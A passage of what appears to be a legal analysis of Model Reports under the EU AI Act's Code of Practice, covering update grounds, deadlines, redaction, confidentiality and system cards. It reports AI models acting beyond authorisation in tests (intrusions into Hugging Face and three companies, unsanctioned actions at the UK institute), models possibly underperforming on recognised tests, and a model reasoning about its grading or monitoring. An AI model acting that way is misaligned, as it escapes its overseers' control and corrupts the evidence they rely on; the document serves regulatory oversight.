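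The objection is weaker if officials do question a company's assessment of itself. In August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The recipients' names are not public, and a request is not a finding against anyone. But a company that assesses itself generously now has to expect questions about that assessment.

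### Marginal-risk clauses

A company may also argue that its model is acceptable because it adds little to risks that already exist. Some Frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses that typically apply when a competitor has released a capable but unsafe model.

For misuse, the argument is somewhat persuasive. In the hospital example, a model without safeguards raised the attackers' chance of success from 2% to 16%. If a competitor already offers such a model, a second one with the same abilities would leave the chance at about 16%. But if the competitor later withdrew its model, the second one alone would keep the chance at 16%. And if every company reasons this way, each can call its own contribution negligible while the public still faces the higher risk.

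The argument is much weaker for loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. The second model nearly doubles the risk, because it could escape whether or not the first one does.

According to Digital Magazin, the AI Office addressed these clauses at the Signatory Taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026 and published its account on 3 August. Maiziere (2026) reports in *Dispatch from Brussels*, a newsletter of the British technology trade association techUK, that the AI Office would allow companies to rely on such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with "appropriate evidentiary and procedural safeguards". He advises signatories to read these conditions carefully because they make the clause considerably narrower than some descriptions suggest.

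Summaries of the meeting differ slightly on what the clauses permit. Maiziere says they let a company match a competitor that has advanced the frontier with an unsafe model. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* says they cover advancing a model's capabilities in response to competitors, while CADE's other article on the meeting says they cover changing a company's safety approach. The last version is the most worrying because a company could use it to justify weaker safeguards on a model it already sells.

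The AI Office's position leaves more room for marginal-risk clauses than the Code's wording might suggest. Measure 4.2 allows a company to proceed only if the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and it makes no exception for competition. The Code also relies on comparison when it eases requirements for similarly safe or safer models, but a company cannot use a reference model if it has reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable. A marginal-risk clause, by contrast, compares the new model with one that the company itself considers unsafe. However, companies write their own acceptance criteria under Measure 4.1, which does not expressly forbid them to take competitors into account.

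It is unclear which circumstances are exceptional and what safeguards the AI Office would consider appropriate. At a minimum, a company relying on such a clause should identify the competing model, show that attackers can obtain it, and estimate the added risk separately for each systemic risk. The company should also record who approved the clause's use. Its failure conditions should include the competitor withdrawing the model or fixing its safeguards, since the comparison would then no longer support the release.

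## When the report must be updated

Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its Model Report after launch if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the model's risks. The test concerns the signatory's argument, so an update may be due even when the model is still safe enough. For example, if a signatory argued that its filters stop nearly all attacks and someone finds a way around them, it needs a new argument, even if it can show that the model could do little harm without the filters.

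The test is objective. If a company's own records contain clear evidence against its case, it has reasonable grounds even if no one there has drawn the conclusion.

For each update, the company must also repeat the full risk assessment, reusing any parts that are still valid, and bring every part of the report up to date.

### Five grounds for an update

Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds. The invented model that solved 41% of its company's hacking tasks can illustrate them. The company adjusted that score to 55.8% to allow for chance and weak elicitation, compared it with a tier that starts at 60%, and launched the model on Monday 1 March 2027.

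The company must update the report if one of the report's failure conditions comes true. It had listed as one such condition any method that gets the model to solve more than 51% of the tasks. In June, university researchers publish a method that gets it to 54%. Chance could add another 4.9 points, bringing the score to 58.9%. That is still below the tier, but it leaves only about one point to cover even better methods, where the company had originally allowed ten. The company has to either defend this much smaller allowance or add safeguards.

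The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances may also change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. If the company lets the model work ten times as long on each task, the model may solve more tasks even though its parameters haven't changed. This ground includes changes that "will" happen, so a company that has already planned a change can't wait for it to take effect before updating the report.

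A change in how people use the model also counts, even if the company had no part in it. In the hospital example, the company based its risk estimate partly on the assumption that no customer could let the model work unattended for days. That assumption becomes false if a customer builds a product that lets the model do so.

The fourth ground for an update is a serious incident or near miss. A near miss is when a serious incident could have happened but didn't, such as an attack on a water utility that fails only because an employee notices it in time. The incident may involve the model or a "similar model", one that the signatory assumes to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. A similar model can be a competitor's, so an incident at one company may oblige another to update its report.

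Read literally, this ground could require every company with a comparable model to update its report after any near miss anywhere. When a company reviews its Framework under Measure 1.3, incidents and near misses count only if they are likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable, but Measure 7.6 has no such limit. The drafters probably didn't intend it to reach so far, because the five grounds are examples of a general test and the recitals call for reporting in proportion to the risk. Still, the difference in wording suggests a lower bar than in Measure 1.3. After a serious incident with its own model, a company should need a good reason not to update its report.

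Finally, the evidence itself may lose its value. Researchers might discover that the model recognises artificial hacking tasks and tries less hard on them, in which case its 41% score would be a poor guide to what it can do on a real network. A better test can have the same effect even if nobody finds a mistake in the old one. For example, SecureBio's harder version of the virology test showed a difference between two OpenAI models that the easier version had not.

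### Three deadlines

How quickly the company must act depends on the reason for the update:

| Reason for the update | Deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company deliberately changes the model and puts the change on the market | It must finish the full risk assessment and the update before the change reaches the market | A version that can use a vulnerability scanner |
| Any other ground | It should finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the ground | The researchers' score of 54% |
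| The model is among the company's most capable on the market | It must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months | The invented model, if the company has nothing better on sale by September |

The deadline for deliberate changes is the strictest, because the company decides when to release them. Adding a tool probably counts as changing the model even if the parameters stay the same. The Code treats versions with different tools as versions of one model, and it lists access to additional tools among the changes that can require an update.

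The Code does not define a reasonable time for the other grounds. This was deliberate, since the Code sets exact limits for first reports on serious incidents, from two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. An update takes longer than an incident report because it may require a new round of tests, which is usually at least four weeks' work. Four to eight weeks therefore seems reasonable if a company has to test the model again. If it only has to correct its description of how customers use the model, a week or two should be enough.

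If a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the company may have to restrict or withdraw it well before the deadline for updating the report.

The six-monthly update applies even if nothing has gone wrong, with three exceptions. A company can skip it if:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the AI Office last received the report or an update
- the company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month
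- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the company has identified.

The exception for unchanged models does not contain the word "materially". On a literal reading, even a small change rules it out, so it will rarely help a company that keeps adjusting a model on its own servers. The exception for an imminent successor depends on a forecast. If a company skips its update on 1 September because it plans to launch a successor on 20 September, and the launch slips to November, the exception no longer applies. The Code has no rule for this case, but it would be sensible to deliver the update as soon as the delay becomes clear.

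### The changelog and delivery

Every update includes a changelog that describes how and why the company changed the report, with a version number and the date of the change. However, the changelog need not state when the company became aware of the problem that prompted the update, and without that date nobody outside the company can judge whether it responded within a reasonable time. A company that wants to show it acted promptly could add the date.

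The company must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming it internally. If the company confirms an update to the invented model's report on Wednesday 1 September 2027, the update is due by Wednesday 8 September. The Code sets no separate deadline for the internal confirmation, so a text that is ready in early August could wait for a board meeting on 1 September. Only the general duty to finish within a reasonable time would limit that delay.

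A company can also use the 15-business-day delay for an update, on the same conditions as for a first report. If the extra days follow the normal five, the company in the example would have until 29 September. But the Code allows the delay "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model". That purpose fits an update for a new version much better than one after an incident, when the company is not trying to launch anything.

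### When the six months begin

Measure 7.6 does not specify whether the six months run from the launch or from the last delivery. In the timetable for the invented model, the company launched on 1 March with an interim report and delivered the full report on 22 March. Its first six-monthly update would be due on 1 September if the six months run from the launch, and on 22 September if they run from delivery of the full report. An update delivered on 8 September would be a week late under the first reading and two weeks early under the second.

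The text is better read as counting from the last delivery. "At least every six months" most naturally limits the gap between one report and the next. The exception for unchanged models also refers to the last time the AI Office received the report or an update. And for Framework reviews, Samwald and colleagues wrote "every 12 months starting from their placing of the model on the market", so they could have used similar wording here if they had meant to count from the launch.

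The European Commission study of Commitment 8 also considers *effet utile*, the EU law principle that a rule should be read in a way that makes it effective. Each update has to rest on the full risk assessment and cover the whole report, so the AI Office loses little if an update restarts the six months, though one might object under this principle that a company could restart them with a trivial update.

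A company can avoid the argument by delivering its first update within six months of launch. It should leave time for the handover, because the six-month rule concerns when the AI Office receives the update. On the stricter reading, a company that confirmed its update on 1 September and took all five business days to deliver it would be too late.

### Monitoring after release

A duty to act on known problems could give companies a reason not to look for them. Measure 3.5 therefore requires signatories to monitor their models after release, partly to find out whether a Model Report needs updating. It lists eleven methods, including user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Companies must consider the list but don't have to use every method. If they build their own products on a model, they must also monitor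 it there.

Outsiders can also find grounds for an update. Unless the model is similarly safe or safer, the company must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought, if available. Evaluators who want protection from retaliation have to follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. If it takes longer than those six weeks to update its report, evaluators may publish findings that contradict the report before the AI Office has a new one.

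Maiziere reports that at the Taskforce meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained to signatories how companies can analyse the use of their models as part of this monitoring. In the Office's view, such evidence complements tests done before release but can't replace them, and it is relevant to several stages of the risk assessment. For the Model Report, usage data is probably most helpful for detecting changes in how the model is used. For example, logs might show that a tenth of customers now let the model work unattended overnight, which no test before launch could have revealed.

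The Code had included a duty to monitor from the start, so Digital Magazin overstates the July change by describing it as a shift from a single test to continuous observation. CADE is more cautious, saying that usage analysis can support the monitoring. Such analysis is of limited use for models that people can download, since the developer sees little of what they do with them.

### The incidents of summer 2026

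Several incidents in the summer of 2026 show how these rules might apply. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, both developers told the Commission about the incidents before making them public.

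In late July, models also acted against real targets during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

Only a model on the market has a report to update, so it matters which models took part. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Opus 4.7 is one of Anthropic's ordinary commercial models. The status of Mythos 5 is less clear. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* reports that Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to selected, vetted partners. If Anthropic offered Mythos 5 on similar terms and at least one partner could use it in the EU, it was probably on the market there.

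The internal OpenAI model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident may never have had a Model Report, but the incident could still require OpenAI to update the report on a similar released model. This partly compensates for how weakly the Code constrains unreleased models. It helps less the further an internal model is ahead of the released ones, because the models become less similar.

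The ground for incidents and near misses clearly applies to Opus 4.7, and to Mythos 5 if it was on the market. Lawyers disagree about whether such events must be reported as serious incidents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required OpenAI's report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The dispute matters less for Model Reports, because a near miss is also a ground for updating them.

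An update may also be required because an earlier assessment was inaccurate. A company that had told the AI Office its model was unlikely to act outside its instructions would now have evidence to the contrary. The ground of changed abilities applies less clearly, since the incidents may have revealed what the models could already do. The ground of changed use does not apply, because the events happened in tests. Whether a failure condition was met depends on what each company had written in its report.

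A company could reply that testers had removed safeguards that protect the public. The UK institute, for example, had switched off the cyber filters of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's case for releasing the model may have rested on those filters. This argument is fair for misuse by customers but weaker for loss of control, because the attempt is evidence of what the model tends to do when nothing blocks it. OpenAI would at least have to check whether its report had described that tendency correctly.

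Outsiders can't easily tell whether either company has updated a report, because updates go to the AI Office. Financial Express reports that both companies were still sending the Commission information about the incidents, but it does not mention any Model Report. That information would not replace an update, though an update could refer to it and so be shorter. One Commission official said the incidents highlighted the importance of monitoring by developers. The AI Office's first formal requests for information also covered this monitoring. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates those requests to 24 August.

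### How much room the wording leaves

"Materially" appears six times in the list of grounds and the test that introduces it. The Code's glossary defines neither "materially" nor "reasonable", so each company is the first to judge what they mean. Martino Lena's objection that companies grade themselves applies here too. IAPP reported in July 2025 that a group of members of the European Parliament had already made a similar complaint, accusing the Commission of allowing weaker provisions on risk assessment and mitigation into the final Code.

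Some vagueness is hard to avoid. A rule that required an update after every gain of five percentage points would mean little across thousands of different tests, and companies could choose tests on which their models gain four. A company could instead measure materiality against its own argument for release. The invented model's figure of 55.8% was 4.2 points below the tier, so a gain of half a point would barely affect that argument, while a gain of four points would remove nearly all of the margin. An official could make the same calculation from the report if the company had stated its safety margin in numbers.

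Precise failure conditions help for the same reason. Once a company has written that its case fails above 51%, it can hardly call a score of 54% immaterial. Vague conditions leave a company much more freedom to dismiss a bad score, so officials should object to them when they receive the first report.

The more serious weakness is that a company does not have to tell the AI Office when it considers an update and decides against it, so officials see only the updates that companies make, with the reasons for them. The AI Office can ask about key decisions, which should include a decision not to update after a serious incident, but officials have to know about the incident before they can ask.

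### Frequent releases

Companies now change their models far more often than every six months. OpenAI revised Astra's system card at least three times in the month of the model's launch, once to cover the always-on agents. Not every revision of a public document reflects a change to the model, but the agents gave Astra a new way of working. OpenAI therefore probably had to update its Model Report before releasing them, unless the report already covered them.

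A company that releases a material change every month has no time to repeat all its tests, so it has to reuse earlier results and test only what the change could affect. The Code allows this, but the company must be able to explain why the old results still hold. If it has trained the model further on computer code, for instance, it would find it hard to justify relying on last month's cyber score.

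Small changes can also add up. Suppose the invented model gains one and a half points in each of three monthly releases. The company might call each gain immaterial, but together they raise the figure from 55.8% to just over 60%, and the company can no longer treat the model as safely below the tier. The company should therefore compare each release with the model described in its last justification, not only with the previous release, because the test in Measure 7.6 is whether that justification still holds.

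For a company's most capable models, the six-monthly update should catch changes that the other grounds miss. The exception for unchanged models doesn't apply if a model has changed even slightly, so the company must assess the combined effect of small changes at least twice a year. But the rule covers only models "amongst" the company's most capable, and the Code does not define how many that includes. If a company launches a clearly better flagship every five months, each one may stop counting as one of its most capable before the first six-monthly update is due. Customers may keep using the older model for years, but unless one of the other grounds applies, the company never has to send the AI Office another report on it.

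## How the report is delivered, redacted and kept confidential

Under Measure 7.7, a signatory may redact the Model Report it gives the AI Office only where national security laws that bind the signatory require it. The same rule applies to every update. The signatory must therefore disclose material it would not publish, including trade secrets in full, which EU law obliges officials to keep confidential.

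### The submission channel

Samwald and colleagues write that providers can deliver a report through a publicly accessible link or a "sufficiently secure channel specified by the AI Office". That channel is EU SEND, the Commission's platform for exchanging documents. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers must use it for documents about their obligations, including Model Reports. Frameworks and serious incident reports go through the same platform.

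A company that publishes its full report could argue that a link is enough, since the Code still allows one. It could avoid the argument by also sending a copy through EU SEND. Measure 7.7 refers to "access" rather than a copy, so a cautious company might prefer to show officials the report on its own premises, but it can't insist on this because the AI Office specifies the channel.

Measure 7.7 does not specify a file format, length or language. The Commission offers separate technical guidance on using the platform. The Commission's *EU SEND* page, written for its competition department, describes encryption, two-factor login and a record of each transmission. That department accepts up to 500 files and 4 gigabytes at a time, with no file above 100 megabytes. It does not accept zip files. The AI Office's limits may differ.

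A written report would fit easily within these limits, but records of long test runs might not. If officials asked for 300 records of 20 megabytes each, the company would have to send them in two transmissions. The competition department also ignores links in the message that accompanies a submission. A company that wants to link to its model specification should therefore put the link in the report itself or, better, attach a fixed copy of the specification.

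The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has stricter rules on delivery. Companies must sign documents with a qualified electronic signature, the EU's most secure type, and a document counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it. A file that officials cannot open does not count as received. The regulation covers the Commission's own model evaluations and proceedings that may lead to fines, so it probably does not apply to an ordinary Model Report. Even so, a company that uploads its report late on launch day risks a dispute about when the report was received. It could avoid this by sending the report a day or two earlier.

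### What a company may withhold

The Code has different rules on redaction for different documents:

| Document | What the signatory may withhold from the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Framework | Nothing |
| Model Report | Whatever national security laws binding the signatory require it to redact |
| Serious incident report | Whatever it must redact to comply with other EU law |
| Report by an outside evaluator or security reviewer | Whatever existing confidentiality obligations protect |

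Commercial secrecy is not a ground for redacting a Model Report. One of the Code's recitals preserves confidentiality obligations "to the extent required by Union law", but it is weak support for such redactions because it also states that the AI Office will handle the information it receives in accordance with Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects trade secrets after delivery. A company worried about disclosing its architecture can describe it at a high level, as Measure 7.1 allows, but it cannot write a detailed description and then redact it.

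When outside evaluators control whether their findings are published, a company should still be able to give their reports to the AI Office, because giving a document to a regulator in confidence is not publication. However, a confidentiality clause in an evaluator's contract could prevent this. Including an evaluator's findings does not mean that the company endorses them.

### The national security exception

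A signatory may redact a passage only if a national security law that binds it requires the redaction. An official's informal request for secrecy or a confidentiality clause in a contract with a ministry is not enough. If the law allows disclosure with the government's permission, the signatory should probably ask for it first, since the law may not require the redaction until the government refuses. The exception also covers the laws of non-EU countries, so an American signatory can rely on US law.

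The Code does not specify who decides whether a law requires redaction. In practice the company decides first, usually because its government has classified the information. The Code does not expressly require the company to mark the redactions, explain them or name the law.

The AI Office can check whether the law exists and applies to the company, and can ask what the missing passage is about. But it can't confirm that the passage contains classified information without reading it. It could ask the government concerned, but the Code doesn't require that government to answer.

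The Commission's rules for fining proceedings would be a useful model. Under them, the Commission may require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and briefly describe each piece of redacted information. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It could hardly treat state secrets that way, but a company could still briefly describe each redaction, as far as the law allows.

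Suppose a US company lets government weapons specialists test whether its model gives useful advice on building a nuclear bomb. The US Atomic Energy Act treats most information about nuclear weapon design as secret, even if a private company produces it. The company probably could not give the AI Office the questions or the model's answers, and perhaps not even the score. But the Act probably would not cover the company's general filters, its security measures or its tests on ordinary nuclear physics, so those would have to stay in the report.

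Outside the nuclear field, US secrecy rules generally cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company that designs and runs its own biological test will usually have no classified results to withhold. Even if publishing the results would be dangerous, that does not justify withholding them from the AI Office.

If a government agency supplied the biological tasks or ran the test, the results could be classified. The agency might also count as an outside evaluator, in which case the company could withhold the agency's report under a confidentiality agreement, even if no law required it to. The company would still have to explain whether and how the agency's findings informed its decision to release the model, unless a national security law prevented that too.

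A company that redacts its report must still justify the risk. If it redacts the decisive test of nuclear risk, the AI Office receives a conclusion without the evidence for it. Officials could reasonably give that conclusion less weight and ask for unclassified evidence, such as a test of how reliably the filters block questions about weapons.

### Who may see the report after delivery

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the AI Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, the interests they must protect include trade secrets, public and national security, and the effective implementation of the Act. Article 78 also requires authorities to have adequate cybersecurity and to delete data they no longer need. It does not prescribe a storage standard, and the encryption in EU SEND protects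 a report mainly while it is being sent.

The EU treaties also impose a duty of professional secrecy, which binds officials even after they leave. This matters because the AI Office needs people with technical skills that AI companies also want. An official who later joins a developer may use general experience gained at the AI Office, but may not reveal what was in a competitor's Model Report.

Several groups outside the AI Office may have reasons to see a report:

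- National authorities do not automatically receive Model Reports. If they are investigating a high-risk AI system, they can ask the AI Office for information about the model behind it, and must then keep that information confidential under Article 78.
- The scientific panel has to go through the AI Office. When the panel asks for help, the AI Office assesses whether to request documents or information from a provider, according to an unofficial copy of the panel's rules, Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*. The panel can therefore raise an alert about a model without having read the Model Report.
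- Independent experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must promise confidentiality and maintain appropriate security. The Commission checks their security arrangements before appointing them and may dismiss them if they fail to protect secrets.
- Foreign regulators may receive confidential information if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate protection. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the Code's chairs urge the AI Office to work closely with other jurisdictions, while respecting trade secrets and being mindful of security risks.

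A competitor's lawyers might also see a report. If the European Commission accuses company A of breaking the Act and company B's Model Report is in the case file, A has a right to use the file in its defence. The Commission normally shows the unredacted file only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not pass the contents on to A. In exceptional circumstances, it can withhold a document even from them if the likely harm to B outweighs the document's importance for A's defence.

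### Asking for a report under the access-to-documents law

Regulation 1049/2001 lets any EU citizen or resident request documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. Applicants don't have to give a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can extend this period in exceptional cases. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider. If it refuses again, the applicant can go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

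Requests for access to documents can take a long time. The European Parliament's *REPORT on public access to documents* notes that the law sets no penalty for missing the 15-day deadline, and cites an Ombudsman inquiry that found systemic delays when applicants asked the Commission to reconsider.

The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If an exception covers only part of a document, the applicant should receive the rest. A request for a Model Report might therefore have very different prospects for different parts:

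| Part of the report | Most likely objection | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery date and version number | An ongoing investigation, if there is one | Fairly good |
| Model specification | None if the company has already published it | Good |
| Case that the risk is acceptable | Commercial interests or an investigation | Partial access at best |
| Test results and sample outputs | Commercial interests, or public security for dangerous material | Poor for details |
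| Six-month plans | Commercial interests | Poor |
| Defences against theft | Public security | Very poor |

A researcher would probably do better to ask first for a dated list of the Model Reports the AI Office has received, because the Commission could find it harder to call such a list commercially sensitive. The access law is also unsuitable for sharing dangerous details. The Commission can't use it to give a document to one trusted researcher on condition of secrecy, because releasing a document to one applicant in effect makes it public.

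### The dispute over X's risk report

No published judgment or Ombudsman decision appears to address a request for a Model Report. The closest case concerns the social media platform X and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and report to the Commission.

On 26 September 2023, a journalist requested X's first report. The Commission refused to examine the document for possible release, arguing that disclosure could be presumed to harm X's commercial interests and an ongoing investigation. The European Ombudsman notes that the Commission later added a third reason, the protection of an independent audit.

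*X's DSA risk assessment*, a published request for the same report, compared such reports to those of restaurant health inspectors, in which the public also has a clear interest. It noted that the Commission does not have to follow a company's objections.

In November 2025, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, recommended that the Commission assess the document individually and consult X if it was unclear what could be released. The Commission did not follow the recommendation, arguing that it could not itself judge which information was commercially sensitive and that the applicant was pursuing a private interest, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report* (2026). Anjinho rejected both arguments. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) closed the case with a finding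 of maladministration on 7 May 2026, more than two and a half years after the request.

The journalist gained little from this because the Ombudsman's findings are not legally binding, as MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026) points out. X had published a redacted version of its report, but the Ombudsman's recommendation also covered the redacted parts, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

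The case is only a partial precedent for Model Reports. Anjinho relied on the DSA's requirement that platforms eventually publish their risk reports, which means that only information that "could reasonably be regarded as sensitive" may stay secret. The AI Act does not require companies to publish Model Reports, and the Code at most requires a public summary, so the Commission would have a stronger argument for presuming that a whole Model Report is confidential. But her view that the Commission must be able to judge commercial sensitivity for itself rests on the access law, so it applies equally to both kinds of report.

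### Leaks and outside scrutiny

Companies have good reason to fear a leak. The Code's chairs expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, so one break-in at the AI Office could expose reports on many of the world's most capable models. An attacker could learn how companies protect their models' parameters, which safeguards have known weaknesses and which attacks succeeded in tests, though the parameters themselves would not be there. A competitor would probably be more interested in the six-month plans.

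The Commission has said little in public about its precautions. When OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a journalist asked how the Commission would keep that access from becoming a security risk. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics. When Anthropic offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the talks also covered secure access, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Both cases concern access to models, which is riskier than access to reports, but they show that secure handling was still under discussion.

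The AI Office's safety unit employs over 40 of its more than 140 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. This expertise is somewhat reassuring, but people hired to examine AI models do not necessarily run the systems that store the reports.

Critics worry that secrecy will weaken the rules. Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that Article 78 lets companies claim trade secrecy with little evidence and leaves regulators to fight for access. He cites a February 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about a credit-scoring company. In his account, the court held that trade secrets cannot justify a blanket refusal to disclose, and that an authority or court, not the company, must decide what deserves protection.

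This criticism is stronger for companies that have not signed than for Model Reports, because signatories have promised to give the AI Office everything except what national security laws protect. Gauci also wanted firms to justify confidentiality claims within 30 days. The Commission's 2026 regulation partly meets this demand by letting the Commission set a deadline, but only in proceedings that may lead to a fine.

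Gauci distinguishes public disclosure from confidential disclosure to a regulator, which he considers a way to protect trade secrets while keeping oversight effective. The Model Report is close to what he recommends. But outsiders can't read it, so they can't check the AI Office's own work. Independent researchers, for example, can't point out a weak argument that officials overlooked.

The case for secrecy is strong for defences against theft and for outputs that could help someone build a weapon, but much weaker for the dates on which companies deliver and update their reports. The AI Office could publish those dates and the version numbers at little risk, and outsiders could then see whether OpenAI and Anthropic had updated any reports after the incidents of summer 2026.

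## How the report differs from public summaries and system cards

People outside the AI Office normally can't read a Model Report, so they rely on what the company publishes. The Code provides for a public summary in some circumstances. Most large developers also publish system cards, which Brundage and colleagues define as descriptions of an AI system's properties and risks. The older term "model card" usually refers to the same kind of document.

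### What Measure 10.2 requires

Under Measure 10.2, a signatory must publish a summarised version of its Model Report, and of any updates to it, "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must include at least a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safety and security mitigations. A signatory need not publish anything about a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

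The company may leave sensitive commercial information out of the public summary, along with details that would weaken its safeguards if published. It does not have to mark or explain what it removed. When a summary lacks detail, readers therefore can't tell whether the full report lacks it too or the company removed it.

A summary with only the minimum content can omit most of what makes a Model Report useful, including the case for accepting the risk, the failure conditions, sample outputs and the six-month plans. In the invented example of the hacking model, the company could write that the model stayed below its cyber tier, that filters screen customers' requests and that it encrypts the model's parameters. The university researchers who later got the model to solve 54% of the tasks would not learn from this summary that the company's case fails above 51%, so they might not know that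 their result met a failure condition.

Measure 10.2 also doesn't set a date for publishing the summary. A company that published one a year after launch would struggle to explain why the public needed the information then but not earlier.

### Who decides whether publication is necessary

The Code does not specify who judges whether a public summary is necessary. In practice the signatory decides first, and the AI Office may later disagree. If a summary were unnecessary whenever the AI Office had the full report, the measure would have no effect, because the AI Office receives a report on every model the duty covers.

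The condition makes more sense if it refers to what people outside the AI Office could do with the information. A hospital could strengthen its network after learning that a new model makes exploits much easier to write. Another developer could look for the same fault in its own model, and researchers could try to repeat a test that gave a worrying result. On this reading, the duty is strongest for models that are close to a dangerous tier or show a new kind of weakness, which are also the models for which a company will want to remove the most information.

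The Code's glossary does not define "necessary", so a company could still object that publication would be helpful in such cases but not strictly necessary.

The Code does not expressly require a company to record a decision not to publish. But its glossary counts measures under Commitment 10, including publication, among the "governance mitigations" for systemic risk. So a decision to publish nothing about a company's most capable model should be one of the key decisions that officials can ask about.

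### Comparison with system cards

Developers now commonly publish pre-release test results in a system card, along with basic details about the model's training and limitations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Neither the AI Act nor the Code requires such a card, so the company decides what to include.

| | Model Report | Summary under Measure 10.2 | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
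| Audience | The AI Office | The public | The public |
| Legal basis in the EU | Commitment 7 of the Code | Measure 10.2, if publication is necessary | None |
| Timing | By the EU launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | No date | The company's choice, often launch day |
| Case for accepting the risk | Detailed, with safety margins | Optional | Optional |
| Failure conditions | Required | Optional | Optional |
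| Raw samples | At least five random ones from each relevant evaluation | Optional | Examples the company chooses, if any |
| Security | The attackers the company plans for and all its defences | A high-level description | As much as the company wants to reveal |
| Future plans | Six months ahead, at a high level | Optional | Optional |
| Updates | When the case for accepting the risk is materially undermined, and usually every six months for the most capable models | Summaries of updates, where necessary | Whenever the company chooses |

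A system card may also contain material that a Model Report does not need. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports how the model treats users under 18 and how often it refuses harmless requests. These results matter to customers and parents but will rarely affect the assessment of a systemic risk.

### What OpenAI's card for Astra covers

OpenAI published the Astra card on launch day, and its opening chapters already contain a good deal of what the Code requires in a Model Report:

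| Required in a Model Report | What the opening chapters contain | Coverage there |
|---|---|---|
| How the company developed the model | Filtered, diverse data and training by reward, as for OpenAI's other reasoning models | Partial |
| How people have used the model | Use as a coding agent inside OpenAI, after a period of restricted access | Partial |
| Test methods and scores | What counts as success, which safeguards were off, and the uncertainty of some scores | Good for the tests described |
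| Samples of the model's output | Chain-of-thought examples that illustrate flagged behaviour | Partial, because OpenAI chose the examples |
| Safety mitigations and their limitations | Training against attacks, filters, monitoring, remaining failures and the limits of monitoring | Good, in summary form |
| Security mitigations | Isolation, encryption, access controls and monitoring | Partial |
| Changes in the wider risk picture | A chain of thought that is harder to monitor | Good for this change |

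In places, the card gives more detail than the Code explicitly requires, such as 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak tests. Half of the prompts in each of these tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This makes the result more convincing, because Astra could not simply have learned that attacker's style.

Other claims are hard to interpret without more detail. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's opening overview gives this ratio but not the number of flags. If GPT-5.6 Sol had ten flags and Astra five, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 30% of the time even if the two models behaved equally well. With 1,000 and 500 flags, such a gap would almost never arise by chance.

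On 9 September, OpenAI added examples it had picked to illustrate cases in which Astra reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored. They help a reader understand what the label means, but because they weren't chosen at random, they can't show how Astra usually reasons. The random samples in a Model Report show that better.

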